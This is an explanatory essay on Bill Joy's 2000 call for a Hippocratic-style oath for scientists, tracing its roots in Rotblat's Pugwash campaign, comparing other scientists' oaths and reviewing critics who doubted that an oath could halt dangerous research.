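# Bill Joy's call for a scientists' ethical oath, and its critics

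## What did Bill Joy ask scientists to promise?

Bill Joy is an American computer scientist who led the design of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems in 1982. In April 2000, when he was Sun's chief scientist, *Wired* magazine published his essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), about three fields of research that he thought might cause human extinction: genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics, in which he included machine intelligence. Joy, who abbreviated the three as GNR, proposed that humanity stop developing the technologies that are too dangerous, which he called relinquishment. He also proposed that scientists and engineers adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, in which doctors traditionally promise to help the sick and do no harm.

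Most of the dispute since then has been about relinquishment. Joy gave the oath only a few lines, and many critics did not discuss it. Those lines come late in the essay and make little sense without the argument before them.

### The case for relinquishment

Joy dated his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil argue in a hotel bar that people were going to become robots or fuse with them. He had thought such ideas were science fiction, but news of working circuits built from single molecules persuaded him that by 2030 machines could be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought might be enough for an intelligent robot. In October 1999 he gave a short version of the warning to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which had just elected him. The Academy later printed the talk as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*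 (2000).

Joy's reasoning starts from self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered virus or a machine that copies itself can keep spreading long after its release. He took one example from a Frank Herbert novel, in which a biologist makes a plague that kills selectively. Another was "gray goo", the nanotechnologists' name for tiny replicators that outcompete natural life and destroy the biosphere. In May 2000, the day after the "I Love You" computer virus struck, Joy told a Harvard audience that someone might soon distribute a "self-propagating bomb" as easily as the virus, The Harvard Crimson reported. In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*, published the same year, he worried less about a James Bond villain than about a normal business venture that ended in a disaster nobody had foreseen.

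Joy also thought GNR technologies would be more accessible than earlier weapons, because using them would require only knowledge. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, at least for a time, and chemical and biological weapons programmes tended to be large operations. He told Walker that biology and nanotechnology were turning into work done on computers, so the barrier to entry would keep falling until it disappeared. Small groups or individuals could then cause destruction on a scale once possible only for states, which he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

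Commerce increased the danger. Governments had developed the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction largely in their own laboratories, but companies were developing GNR technologies for sale, under competitive pressure, and had nothing to gain from publicizing the dangers. Each advance looked sensible on its own. Joy relied on other people's guesses for the size of the overall risk. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, a self-confessed optimist, gave humanity only a better than even chance of surviving.

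Joy considered two other responses to the danger before he proposed his own. Some people wanted to settle space quickly, so that no single disaster could reach everyone. Joy asked who would be responsible for the billions left behind, and doubted that the settlers would leave their problems on Earth. Others proposed defensive shields, such as the immune system for the biosphere imagined by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, in which machines would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy objected that such a system could attack the biosphere itself, as a human immune system sometimes attacks the body. In the Walker interview he added, more generally, that an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to stop every virus, including those nobody has seen before.

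The weakest part of Joy's argument is his dismissal of shields against genetic engineering and robotics. He rejected both kinds of shield in two sentences, asserting that the side effects of building them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. It is hard to see why that should hold for a vaccine or for better disease surveillance, and a defence that stops most outbreaks is worth having even if it misses some. But from these rejections he concluded that the only realistic alternative left was relinquishment, which he defined as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. This goes further than a ban on weapons, because it covers finding things out as well as building them. He did not list the knowledge he had in mind. He wrote that people would first have to agree on where they wanted to go,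 and might then understand what to give up.

Joy did have a precedent in the United States' decision to abandon its biological weapons programme unilaterally and without preconditions. By Joy's account, the Americans had realized that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so a programme meant to protect the country would end up arming rogue states and terrorists. Two treaties followed, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The parallel with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) is good as far as copying is concerned. It is much weaker on who has to stop, because a government closing its own military programme gives up far less than an industry abandoning a profitable line of research.

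Joy's answer to this difficulty was verification, meaning checks that everyone is keeping to the agreement. He argued that the more forbidden work resembles legitimate work, the harder it is to check. In 1945 the two had been fairly easy to tell apart, because nuclear technology had reasonably distinct civil and military uses and tests gave off measurable radioactivity. GNR technologies do not divide that way. Inspectors would need a regime like the one for biological weapons "but on an unprecedented scale", covering computer networks as well as laboratories, and companies would have to open up work they regarded as secret property. Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom of action, and suggested new forms of intellectual property protection to make the openness bearable. The biological weapons regime was not a strong model, because the 1972 convention has no inspectorate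 and diplomats were still negotiating how to check compliance with it when he wrote.

### The oath passage

Joy presented the oath as one more thing that verification would require. He wrote that scientists and engineers must adopt a strong code of ethical conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath, and must have the courage to blow the whistle when necessary, "even at high personal cost". He did not spell out how the code would help inspectors, but the context suggests that it would give them informants. An inspector who visits a commercial laboratory may be unable to tell a vaccine project from a weapons project, but the people who work there can. On this reading, the most important promise is to report treaty violations.

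Joy also presented the code as an answer to Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics and one of the most senior surviving members of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Fifty years after Hiroshima, Bethe had called on all scientists to "cease and desist" from creating, developing, improving or manufacturing nuclear weapons and other weapons of potential mass destruction. This adds a duty to refuse work, which a scientist can fulfil without reporting anybody. Joy extended it to people in the GNR fields, asking them to show vigilance and personal responsibility and to avoid bringing about mass destruction, whether by weapons or by knowledge.

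Bethe's rule is hard to extend beyond weapons work. A physicist designing a warhead knows what the work is for, but a biologist studying how a virus spreads may be looking for a treatment. That biologist could follow Bethe's rule fully and still produce the sort of knowledge Joy wanted scientists to forgo. Whether this would break the oath depends on its wording, which Joy did not supply. He also did not name a body to administer the oath, a penalty for breaking it, or any protection for whistleblowers who suffer serious personal consequences.

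Joy came closer to giving an example of the promise a few pages later, when he discussed his own work on making software reliable. He had always believed that this work made the world safer. If he came to believe the opposite, he wrote, he would be morally obligated to stop, and he could imagine such a day. In this example, the worker judges the consequences of the work without an inspector.

Joy also writes in the essay that he had suggested the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take up the GNR dangers as an extension of its work with the Pugwash Conferences, the arms control meetings held since 1957. In his view, those meetings had begun about fifteen years too late. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, a leading figure in Pugwash, was already campaigning for a scientists' oath, but his name does not appear in the essay or its footnotes. Joy credited Bethe alone, and the footnote to the oath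 passage cites a letter that Bethe wrote to President Clinton in 1997. Joy may well have known of Rotblat's campaign, but the text gives no evidence that he drew on it.

### The proposal after the essay

Joy spent much of 2000 speaking about the essay in public, giving at least one talk a week, according to Dixon (2000) in *Manifest Technology*. Dixon also remarked that Joy had offered few practical measures beyond relinquishment. Joy later told an interviewer that he had left out solutions because they would have made the essay less striking. He said he had published a short list of suggestions in the *Washington Post* soon after the essay appeared, and wished the list had received more attention.

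In August 2000, Joy published a list of proposals in the French newspaper *Libération*. *Gare aux robots cinglés* (roughly, "Beware of crazy robots") first suggested that society could encourage scientists and technologists to draw up their own Hippocratic oath (Joy, 2000). Joy also wanted new technologies to be assessed through public debate. He thought companies that wanted to use dangerous techniques should have to buy heavy insurance, which would push them towards less risky ones. Work on the genomes of smallpox and other deadly diseases should be done in secure laboratories under international control, he argued, even when a business was paying for it, and a few technologies, such as unlimited nanotechnology, should be banned outright.

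Here Joy limited relinquishment to a few named practices and no longer tied the oath to verification. He listed the oath first among what he called simple things to do, said scientists would write it themselves, and did not mention whistleblowing. The insurance proposal works differently, because a high premium gives a company a reason to avoid dangerous research whatever its staff have sworn.

In the autumn, Joy took the idea to a conference in Camden, Maine. According to Regan (2000), in *'Do no harm,' scientists are told*, he wanted all scientists to take a pledge like the one doctors take, never to use their skills to do harm. Regan noted that a London group, the Institute for Social Invention, had already written such an oath and collected the signatures of 18 Nobel laureates.

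By February 2001, Joy was proposing stricter measures alongside the oath. Scheinin (2001) reported in *Guiding Science* that Joy put three ideas to an audience of 200 at a forum in San Francisco's Grace Cathedral: a Hippocratic oath of responsibility for scientists, a price on risk that companies would have to enter in their accounts, and limits on free speech to stop dangerous technical knowledge from spreading. The proposed speech limits have drawn separate objections that have little to do with oaths. Joy said he could imagine giving up genetic research that might save a child from incurable cancer if the danger to everyone else was great enough. Ken Culver, a geneticist at the drug company Novartis, replied that everyone's health was at stake in such research too. The roboticist Manuela Veloso offered to close her laboratory if Joy would shut down Sun, since her robots depended on fast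 computers like the ones he had helped to create.

Veloso's offer also points to a weakness in the oath. Joy's own test was whether his work made the world safer. He had written in the essay that he might be building tools for the technology that replaces the human species, but he stayed at Sun for another two and a half years.

Scheinin's report also mentions two recent news stories relevant to the proposal. In 1990, Russian scientists had combined anthrax with a soil bacterium and obtained a strain that resisted vaccines. The Soviet Union had by then joined the Biological Weapons Convention, the eighteen-year-old treaty that Joy cited as embodying the American renunciation of such weapons. In Australia, researchers trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice had accidentally created a disease that killed the animals. A promise to refuse weapons work would not have stopped the Australians,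 because they intended no harm.

Joy returned to the oath after he left Sun in September 2003. In *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, an interview for *Wired*, Reiss (2003) asked whether he wanted the government to restrict technology as it was restricting civil liberties in the war on terrorism. Joy said no. He argued that centralized strategies did not work, and gave the example of the Pentagon's Total Information Awareness programme, a plan for mass surveillance. He said "Physician, heal thyself", meaning that people in the various scientific communities had to police themselves. He thought a Hippocratic oath for scientists would be useful, wanted international organizations to take the lead in promoting ethical conduct, and praised Pugwash for its work on nuclear policy.

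He also told Reiss that he stood by everything he had written in 2000, but his proposal had changed. In the essay, the oath supported a verification regime of unprecedented reach, and a whistleblower could presumably have gone to its inspectors. In the interview, the scientific communities do the policing, and the proposal depends much more on the oath. This avoids the intrusion into private and commercial life that Joy had expected people to resist, but it also removes the outside check, which was his answer to the problem that legitimate and forbidden research look alike. He seems to have recognized this gap, since he told Reiss that he had written two book manuscripts to follow the essay and was holding back the second because its prescriptions did not satisfy him.

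In 2004 he proposed giving the self-policing communities more power. Heron, in *Bill Joy in NYT*, quotes a *New York Times Magazine* article by Jon Gertner in which Joy suggested letting guilds of scientists decide who may see ideas that could do great harm. "Perhaps there would be secrets," he told Gertner; nobody should be able to get the code of the plague or the flu just by wanting it. Businesses whose research their peers judged risky would have to insure against catastrophe. A guild could then refuse to give a company genomic information, and the cost of insurance could bankrupt the company. This goes well beyond a promise to behave well, because scientists would control what other people may learn. Somebody outside the guild, most likely a legislature, would still have to make the insurance compulsory.

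Joy was still advocating insurance and secrecy two years later. In 2006 remarks that appear in the Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy suggests insurance as risk reduction mechanism for nanotechnology*, he proposed to "price catastrophe into the cost of doing business" in place of regulation, so that actuaries would make the most dangerous products too expensive to sell. Huang (2006), in *How much do we need to know?*, summed up Joy's message that summer as a call to limit access to information and technologies that could give malicious people unprecedented power.

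Joy has since retired from venture investing. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *William Nelson Joy*, an undated profile, describes him as working on a memoir that will update the thoughts in his *Wired* essay. He has also announced a talk on computing from 1975 to 2025 and beyond. The summary in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Laude × CSGE* lists the future of AI and "the challenges ahead" as topics but does not mention an oath.

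## Where did the idea of a scientists' oath come from, and who supported it?

Scientists and writers had been proposing such oaths for decades when Joy took up the idea. Bertolt Brecht included one in the penultimate scene of his play *Life of Galileo*, and according to *Hippocratic oath for scientists?* (Smith, 2007), he had thought of it before the atomic bombing of Japan. A physicist at Berkeley tried to introduce an oath in 1970, and British and Argentine scientists circulated their own in the late 1980s. By the time of Joy's essay, the most prominent advocate was Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb and then campaigned against nuclear weapons for half a century.

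### Rotblat and the Pugwash Conferences

Rotblat learned early from his teacher, the physicist Ludwik Wertenstein, that scientists always bear responsibility for the consequences of their work, according to Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat* (2009). He nevertheless joined the Manhattan Project because he thought Germany was developing an atomic bomb, and he resigned when he learned that the German effort had failed (Milne and Hinde, *Joseph Rotblat 1908-2005*, 2005). A biographical note to Rotblat's *Science and Humanity at the Turn of the Millennium* (1999) describes him as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. He could have sincerely sworn to use science only for humanity's benefit both when he joined and when he left.

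In 1954 Rotblat explained the hydrogen bomb on BBC television and repeated the official claim that it produced little more radioactivity than the Hiroshima bomb. A few months later he met a Japanese scientist who had taken measurements on a fishing boat caught in the fallout from an American test. He worked out from the data that the bomb was far dirtier than he had told viewers, and he published the finding although the British government tried to stop him, as Rotblat (1998) recalled in *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement*. Rotblat exercised his responsibility as a scientist in this case by telling the public more, whereas Joy later wanted to keep some knowledge from the public.

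The television programme also introduced Rotblat to the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was about to draft a public warning about nuclear war. Albert Einstein signed it just before he died, and Russell released it in July 1955 as the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. Rotblat, at 46, was the youngest of its eleven signatories. The manifesto called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger. Two years later, 22 scientists from ten countries on both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. Rotblat became the first secretary-general of the Pugwash Conferences and later their president. He and the organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

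The responsibility of scientists was the third item on the agenda of the founding Pugwash meeting in 1957, after the hazards of nuclear energy and its international control. Pugwash then spent most of the Cold War on arms control. In *Fifty Pugwash Conferences*, a talk he gave four months after Joy's essay, Rotblat (2000) complained that it had done very little on responsibility in recent years. The founding meeting had also adopted a list of common beliefs, including that "scientific and technical progress is irreversible" and that science develops best when nobody imposes dogma on it from outside. A scientist could hold those beliefs and still take an oath, but they are hard to reconcile with relinquishment.

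Rotblat (1999) gave his fullest argument for scientists' responsibility in *The social conscience of scientists*, published in the magazine *Physics World*. He accepted that scientists' claim that they only studied nature, while other people applied the results, was perhaps tenable when decades separated a discovery from its use. By the 1990s the use could follow at once, and the same people often did both the research and the application. Scientists also understood the technical problems better than politicians or the average citizen, and he thought this knowledge brought responsibility. He added that scientists had a more self-interested reason to control themselves, since the public could otherwise cut their funds or impose restrictions that harmed science.

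This is a good argument against a scientist who foresees a harmful use and ignores it. It is less convincing when nobody can yet foresee how the research will be used, which was the biologist Lewis Wolpert's main objection.

### The campaign for an oath

Rotblat brought the oath to a world audience in December 1995 with his Nobel lecture, *Nobel Peace Prize Acceptance Speech* (Rotblat, 1995). He blamed scientists for much of the arms race and quoted Lord Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, who thought that laboratory technicians, not field commanders, proposed new warheads. If that is right, technicians could have a large effect by refusing. Rotblat read out Bethe's appeal to stop work on weapons of mass destruction and predicted that the arms race would end if all scientists heeded it. He then called for ethical guidelines, "perhaps in the form of a voluntary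 Hippocratic Oath", which he thought would be especially valuable for people starting their careers.

In the same passage, Rotblat said that whistleblowing should become part of the scientist's ethos, even though it might bring reprisals. He cited Mordechai Vanunu, the technician who went to prison for revealing Israel's nuclear weapons work. Like Rotblat, Joy discusses the oath, whistleblowing and Bethe's appeal together. Joy may have combined them independently, but the close overlap suggests that he knew of Rotblat's campaign, perhaps at second hand.

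Rotblat repeated the call at a British Pugwash meeting at the Royal Society in 1997. Physics World's *Nobel Prize winner calls for ethics oath* reported that Jack Boag, of the Institute of Cancer Research, pointed out from the floor that an American student group was already promoting one. The campaign peaked in the summer and autumn of 1999. In late June Rotblat, by then 90, addressed the student group's conference in San Diego. He also spoke at the World Conference on Science (1999), which UNESCO and the International Council for Science held in Budapest the same week. The physicist Gérard Toulouse (1999), in *The Century of Evaluation*, reported a consensus at Budapest on the importance of ethics in science, which is much easier to agree on than an oath.

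On 19 November Rotblat set out his case in the journal *Science*. Times Higher Education's *Rotblat pushes for an ethics oath* (1999) reported that scientists and administrators from around the world had contacted him since his Budapest speech, and that he had held informal talks with members of the Royal Society. He did not expect quick results from the British academies, because "it takes time before things percolate through".

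Rotblat came closest to Joy's relinquishment in a September 1999 essay, *Science and Humanity in the 21st Century*. Rotblat (1999) argued that the natural sciences had outrun the social sciences, so that people could destroy themselves before they had learned to live without war. He much preferred to speed up the social sciences, but because that might take too long, he was also willing to slow down some natural science. He put preventing grave dangers ahead of the freedom of research, writing, "We don't have to pursue every idea that comes into our heads." But he described the restraint as temporary and wanted scientists to impose it on themselves through a code of conduct, whereas Joy would have set no time limit and wanted inspectors.

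Rotblat proposed other measures alongside the oath. He wanted universities to teach ethics before asking students to take a pledge, and national academies of science to make ethical issues an explicit part of their work. He also wanted the academies to set up committees to look for harmful long-term effects in proposed research, starting with genetic engineering and using internationally agreed criteria. He modeled these on the hospital committees that must approve any research on patients. Such a committee could question a project even if its scientists meant no harm, so it would probably do more than the oath to prevent accidents.

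His claims for the oath were modest. In all his 1999 essays he wrote that it would "at the least" have an important symbolic value, and that it might also make young scientists more aware of the wider issues and start them thinking. He acknowledged to Times Higher Education that a pledge would hardly be binding. In Oslo he had described a much larger effect, but it depended on every weapons scientist refusing to work, and he did not suggest that a pledge taken at graduation would bring that about.

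### What the Student Pugwash pledge requires

Rotblat endorsed the four-sentence pledge of Student Pugwash USA, the American student branch of the Pugwash movement, rather than writing an oath of his own.

The first sentence commits signers to work for a better world in which people use science and technology "in socially responsible ways". The second contains the only prohibition, which is that signers will not use their education "for any purpose intended to harm human beings or the environment". Rotblat thought this was incompatible with a career in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but the wording does not quite rule one out. A warhead designer who believes in deterrence could sign in good faith, on the grounds that the weapon's purpose is to prevent a war. Because the sentence prohibits only intended harm, it also does not cover the kind of disaster Joy feared most, in which an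 ordinary business venture goes wrong.

In the third sentence, signers promise to consider the ethical implications of their work before acting, throughout their careers. They can keep this promise and still go ahead with anything, provided they have thought about it first. In the last sentence, they acknowledge that the demands may be great and say they are signing because individual responsibility is "the first step on the path to peace". This adds no further duty.

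The pledge does not commit signers to reporting anyone, although Rotblat and Joy both wanted scientists to blow the whistle. It also leaves "harm" and "socially responsible" undefined, which Student Pugwash USA's *The Pugwash Pledge* presents as deliberate. The group recommends a broadly utilitarian approach and reliance on good evidence, but signers decide for themselves what acting ethically means. This makes the pledge acceptable to people with very different views, but it also makes it hard for anyone else to show that a signer has broken it.

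Thousands of students signed the pledge in the 1990s and 2000s, according to the group. It has since replaced the signature with something closer to a short course. Applicants study for eight to ten hours, submit an essay or similar project on how they will apply what they learned, and may rewrite the pledge to suit their field. Reviewers send back work that shows too little commitment, and the group may contact signers a year later to ask whether the pledge has changed anything they did. Rotblat mainly hoped an oath would make people think, so this version suits his purpose better than the original, though far fewer people are likely to finish it.

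The British branch has kept the old text almost unchanged and collects names through an online form. The counter on British Pugwash's page *The Student / Young Pugwash Oath* showed 53 names in July 2026.

### Other oaths

The earliest American attempt at a scientists' oath went badly, mainly because its author made it compulsory. In 1970 Charles Schwartz, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote an oath affirming that science should serve "the general enhancement of life" and should not harm people. UC Davis' *Some Pledges for Scientists and Engineers* includes the text. Schwartz first asked his colleagues to add an oath to the graduation ceremony, as Rotblat later proposed, but found no interest. He then announced that he would require it of any student who wanted to take his class or do research with him.

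Schwartz described the reaction in an interview with the historian Finn Aaserud (1987), *Charles Schwartz*. Some colleagues stopped speaking to him, and others sat at the back of his first class taking notes. The faculty's committee on academic freedom concluded that he had set an ideological test for entering a classroom, and the chancellor formally reprimanded him. Schwartz conceded that forcing an oath on people was obnoxious, but said that he had asked only for a spoken acknowledgement and had eventually admitted everyone. He also said that nobody had answered when he asked whom the oath excluded. He did not retract the oath or repeat the experiment.

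The committee had the better argument, since a student who needs the course is not free to refuse. Berkeley students had separately started a voluntary pledge against war research, which caused no comparable trouble and gained 100 new signers around a day of events that March, as Schwartz (1970) reported in *Report of Activities from Berkeley*. Rotblat's oath was also voluntary, but he wanted universities to make it a customary part of graduation, and a student who stayed silent at the ceremony might well feel some pressure.

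In Britain the engineering professor Meredith Thring proposed a statement for scientists in 1971. A revised version became a public campaign in 1987, supported by the radical British Society for Social Responsibility in Science. The Scientist's *Scientists Urged to Sign Ethics Oath* reported 19 initial signatories, including three Nobel laureates: the biochemist John Kendrew, the physicist Abdus Salam, and Maurice Wilkins, who shared the prize for the structure of DNA. They signed the Institute for Social Inventions oath, which Regan connected with Joy in 2000 and which Science for Peace's *An Oath for Scientists?* reproduces. The number of laureates supporting the campaign reportedly rose from three in 1987 to 18 in 2000.

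Signers of the British oath vow to practise with conscience and dignity, and to "strive" to apply their skills with respect for humanity, the earth and all its species. They also vow not to let nationality, politics, prejudice or material advancement come between their work and this duty. The clause on material advancement bears directly on Joy's worry about commercial research, and the institute later offered the oath to executives as well as scientists. But the oath does not specify any kind of work that signers must refuse. The laureates who signed it also had little to lose, so their signatures are better evidence of the oath's prestige than of scientists' willingness to make sacrifices for it.

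Guillermo Lemarchand and other mostly Argentine scientists wrote the Buenos Aires oath of 1988. It commits signers to work only on research they personally believe is "truly in the best interests of society and peace", whereas the American pledge requires only that they have no harmful purpose. Lemarchand had also gathered the history of earlier attempts, including efforts to get Pugwash to adopt an oath, so the idea had been circulating in the movement before Rotblat made it famous. Several American disarmament groups wrote a narrower pledge never to take part in the design, production or use of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or in research the signer has reason to believe will serve them. This pledge is the closest of these texts to Bethe's appeal, and one of the few where an outsider could check whether signers comply.

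Rotblat (2003), in *Science and Human Values*, drew attention to an oath of the European Physical Society. Its signers promise to do nothing they consider an obvious detriment to the human race, and to try to stop any harmful use of their work that they discover later. This oath fits Joy's ideas better than the student pledge does, because it covers research that began innocently and requires scientists to act if it is later misused. In the same speech, Rotblat quoted the physicists', British and students' wordings and recommended the students' version for graduates. He also called for legal immunity for whistleblowers.

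Two years after Rotblat's death, the British government's chief scientific adviser, David King, published an ethical code for scientists, which Smith connected with this tradition. King asked scientists to minimise and justify any adverse effect of their work on people, animals or the environment. Unlike the student pledge, his code applies to unintended harm.

### Who supported Joy?

Joy's essay attracted plenty of praise, but very little of it concerned the oath. In July 2000, Wired's *Rants & Raves* printed a selection of responses. Leslie Berlowitz, the executive officer of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, promised serious long-term studies of the issues he raised. Harold Kroto, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, shared Joy's apprehension but thought the only realistic check was to keep educating policymakers and the public. Mel Schwartz, a Nobel laureate in physics, thought the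 problems were real and probably closer than most people imagined, and called for wide discussion. The Los Angeles chapter of Physicians for Social Responsibility gave Joy its Caldicott Award for 2000. None of them endorsed relinquishment or mentioned an oath in their letters.

Two less famous correspondents came closer to the idea of an oath. David Isles, a mathematician at Tufts University, suggested starting with the individual technician, and recalled that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had publicly refused in 1947 to help Boeing develop missiles. David Morton, a historian of engineering, told Joy that he could make a real difference by teaching engineers and scientists to refuse research that clearly did not improve ordinary people's lives. Both wanted individuals to refuse certain work, the part of Joy's proposal that came from Bethe, but neither asked for a formal promise.

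The American Academy of Arts and Sciences did as it had promised. Its *Governance of Innovation in the Biosciences* describes a series of meetings in 2000 and 2001 on genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and a working group under Carl Kaysen of MIT. The group examined the claim, which it attributed to Joy and others, that existing ways of governing new technology were dangerously inadequate. According to the Academy, it then concentrated on biotechnology and picked out three issues for possible further study. Joy got the serious hearing he had asked for, but this did not amount to support for his remedies.

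Pugwash would have been Joy's natural ally. Its council met in Cambridge in August 2000 and recommended, without mentioning Joy, that scientists draw up an ethical code to help prevent the misuse of science (Pugwash, 2000). In his talk at the same conference, Rotblat praised the students' campaign for the pledge and warned that rapid advances in technology might cause profound social disturbances, for which the public would blame scientists. He did not mention Joy in that talk or in his 2003 speech.

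No reply to Joy by Rotblat or another leading Pugwash figure has come to light. The nearest thing to a Pugwash response came from outside the organisation. In an interview about Joy's essay for *New Perspectives Quarterly*, the French economist Jacques Attali proposed a new movement, modelled on Pugwash, to make people aware of the perils and promises of science. He also said that nobody would renounce science. Molloy (2001), in *Fukuyama on Bill Joy's relinquishment*, copied the interview from an address on Pugwash's website, so somebody there had evidently noticed the debate. The Pugwash circle's support for the oath is well documented, but support for Joy's essay or for relinquishment is not.

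## Could an oath stop dangerous research?

Most critics who called Joy's proposals unworkable meant relinquishment, but several of their objections also apply to an oath. A few critics criticized the oath itself.

### Scientists who refuse

Otto Kunst, a radiologist, asked in a letter to Wired whether moral rules for scientists could keep all of them away from knowledge that might cause human extinction. He argued that once people know something is possible, somebody will eventually do it, especially in a free society. Jim Clark, the founder of Silicon Graphics and Netscape, doubted that any group of scientists could be large enough to halt a harmful line of research. Max More, who led a libertarian-leaning group called the Extropians, dismissed relinquishment as "unworkable" in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. David Kaplan, a questioner at the Camden conference, also raised the problem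 of people who would not go along. Joy answered that restraint could reduce the risk, though not to zero.

The strength of that answer depends on the period considered. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 teams work in a dangerous field and that each has a 1 percent chance per year of producing a catastrophic result. The chance that at least one team does so in a given year is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 percent. If 90 teams take an oath and stop, the yearly chance falls to 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6 percent. But over 30 years the other ten teams put in 300 team-years of work, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95 percent. The chance reaches 50 percent after about eight months with 100 teams and after about seven years with ten.

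In this example, the oath delays the result but does not prevent it. The delay could still be valuable. Kurzweil told Wired that giving up a few specific technologies would not solve the problem by itself, but would allow more time to develop defences.

The sums assume that the teams are independent and equally risky, that the risk per team never changes, that signers stop completely, and that nobody takes their place. Some of these assumptions make the oath look more effective than it would be. For example, the people most willing to sign are probably the careful ones. If the 90 signers each had a 0.5 percent yearly chance of causing a disaster and the ten refusers each had a 5.5 percent chance, the average would still be 1 percent, but the oath would cut the overall yearly chance only from 64 to 43 percent. On the other hand, the refusers might work more slowly without the signers' published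 results, or have trouble recruiting.

### Uses nobody foresees

Scientists who sign an oath may still not know which work to refuse. Michael Dertouzos, the head of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, argued in MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000) that people can seldom tell where a technology is going. Engineers built time-shared computers in 1963 to spread the cost of a $2 million processor. The American military's research agency built the Arpanet, a forerunner of the internet, so that its contractors could share machines instead of buying more. Both projects became important because they let people share information. Radar began as a tool of war and became essential to air transport. Dertouzos doubted that people could judge, even with hindsight, whether cars had been good for society, so he saw no way to decide in advance which technologies to forgo.

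Dertouzos was arguing against relinquishment, and most of his examples are of unexpected benefits. Kurzweil, who also opposed giving up whole fields, replied in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* that nobody has to foresee every use of a technology to see some of the danger. His example was a world in which every college biotechnology laboratory could make self-replicating pathogens. Dertouzos answered that the ratio of good to evil uses stays roughly constant because the ratio of good to evil people does. Even if he was right, a constant ratio does not address Joy's worry about how much damage one malicious person could do. Dertouzos did accept ethical guidelines as a partial remedy, and his original column advised people to be ready to stop when danger was imminent. He could have supported an oath to stop in such cases without contradicting himself.

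Wolpert addressed the oath itself in a July 2002 reply to Rotblat. He held that reliable scientific knowledge is ethically neutral and that ethical questions arise only when someone applies it to make a product. In the 1960s, biologists moved the nuclei of older frog cells into eggs to find out whether an embryo loses genes, or permanently switches them off, as it develops. Some of the eggs grew into cloned frogs, but cloning was incidental to the experiment, so an oath would have given the biologists no reason to stop.

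The frog experiments are a good example of harmless curiosity with large consequences, but anyone who later set out to clone a mammal knew what the work was for. The student pledge covers a signer's whole career, so it can apply to this later research even if it was useless during the early experiments.

Wolpert also objected on political grounds, because he did not think scientists or any other experts had the right to make ethical decisions for the public. In a democracy, he argued, elected representatives decide how to use knowledge, and the scientist's special duty is to make the work and its possible applications public. He added that scientists rarely control applications anyway, because industry and government have the money. If so, a few refusals do not override the voters, because their government can hire somebody else. His objection becomes serious only if nearly everyone refuses,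 as Rotblat hoped weapons scientists would. In response to that possibility, Wolpert asked whether anyone would have praised Western scientists for refusing to build the atomic bomb if Germany had then built one and won the war.

Wolpert's preference for openness suits genetically modified food much better than it suits the knowledge Joy feared most. Publishing the design of a new pathogen informs voters, but it also gives the design to anyone who wants to make the pathogen.

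### Pressure from governments and employers

McGinnis (2010), a law professor at Northwestern University, made the most complete case against the oath in *Accelerating AI*. He took Joy to be asking computer scientists to swear off any research that might lead to machines able to displace humanity. He expected many to refuse because they did not share Joy's forecasts. He thought many governments would not let their scientists keep such an oath, since computing advances matter so much to national defence, and industry would offer the rest large rewards for breaking it. Scientists who still wanted to comply would struggle to predict which discoveries would advance AI in the long run.

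McGinnis overstated the oath's role in Joy's plan, which relied mainly on inspection, but his reasons for doubting the oath are good. Disagreement over forecasts may be the hardest problem to overcome, since someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has no moral reason to sign. Even when a government lets a scientist leave, the work may continue, as it did after Rotblat left the Manhattan Project.

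McGinnis wrote that people could do AI research in a garage, which would make a ban very hard to enforce. This supporting point is weaker now because companies train the most capable systems in enormous data centres. There are therefore fewer teams to persuade or inspect, though the commercial rewards have grown too.

Chris Markham, an engineer at Adobe, told Wired that the commercial pressure was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by going ahead whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone held back. An oath helps only if the signers trust one another to keep it or face a penalty for breaking it. Markham thought venture capitalists should take the lead by asking hard ethical questions along with questions about revenue.

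McGinnis's own remedy was to speed up work on "friendly" AI, meaning systems that would not use their autonomy to endanger people. He wanted the American government to fund the research. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that both advanced AI and had suitable safeguards, much as the National Institutes of Health choose medical research. The programme would start small and grow if it worked. If friendly systems kept a head start in computing power, they could help find ways to guard against dangerous ones.

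McGinnis's plan has an advantage over an oath because it pays scientists to do something instead of asking them to give something up. But it also requires foresight. McGinnis admitted that the government lacked a clear definition of friendly AI, and his reviewers would have to guess which projects would turn out safe, just as a scientist under oath would have to guess which would turn out dangerous. The plan would also help only indirectly with engineered diseases. A government could fund safety research and let scientists take an oath as well.

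Scientists who keep their oath may lose their jobs. Nigel Albery of the Institute for Social Inventions called this probably the most important issue in getting its oath accepted. Regan quoted two suggestions from him. The first was to make the oath part of a profession's graduation ceremony, so that the professional association might put some pressure on the employer. The second was a fund that people could pay into, to finance alternative institutes with jobs for "refugee" scientists. Albery counted four or five such institutes on the European continent, which could have employed a few dissenters but hardly the staff of a large industry.

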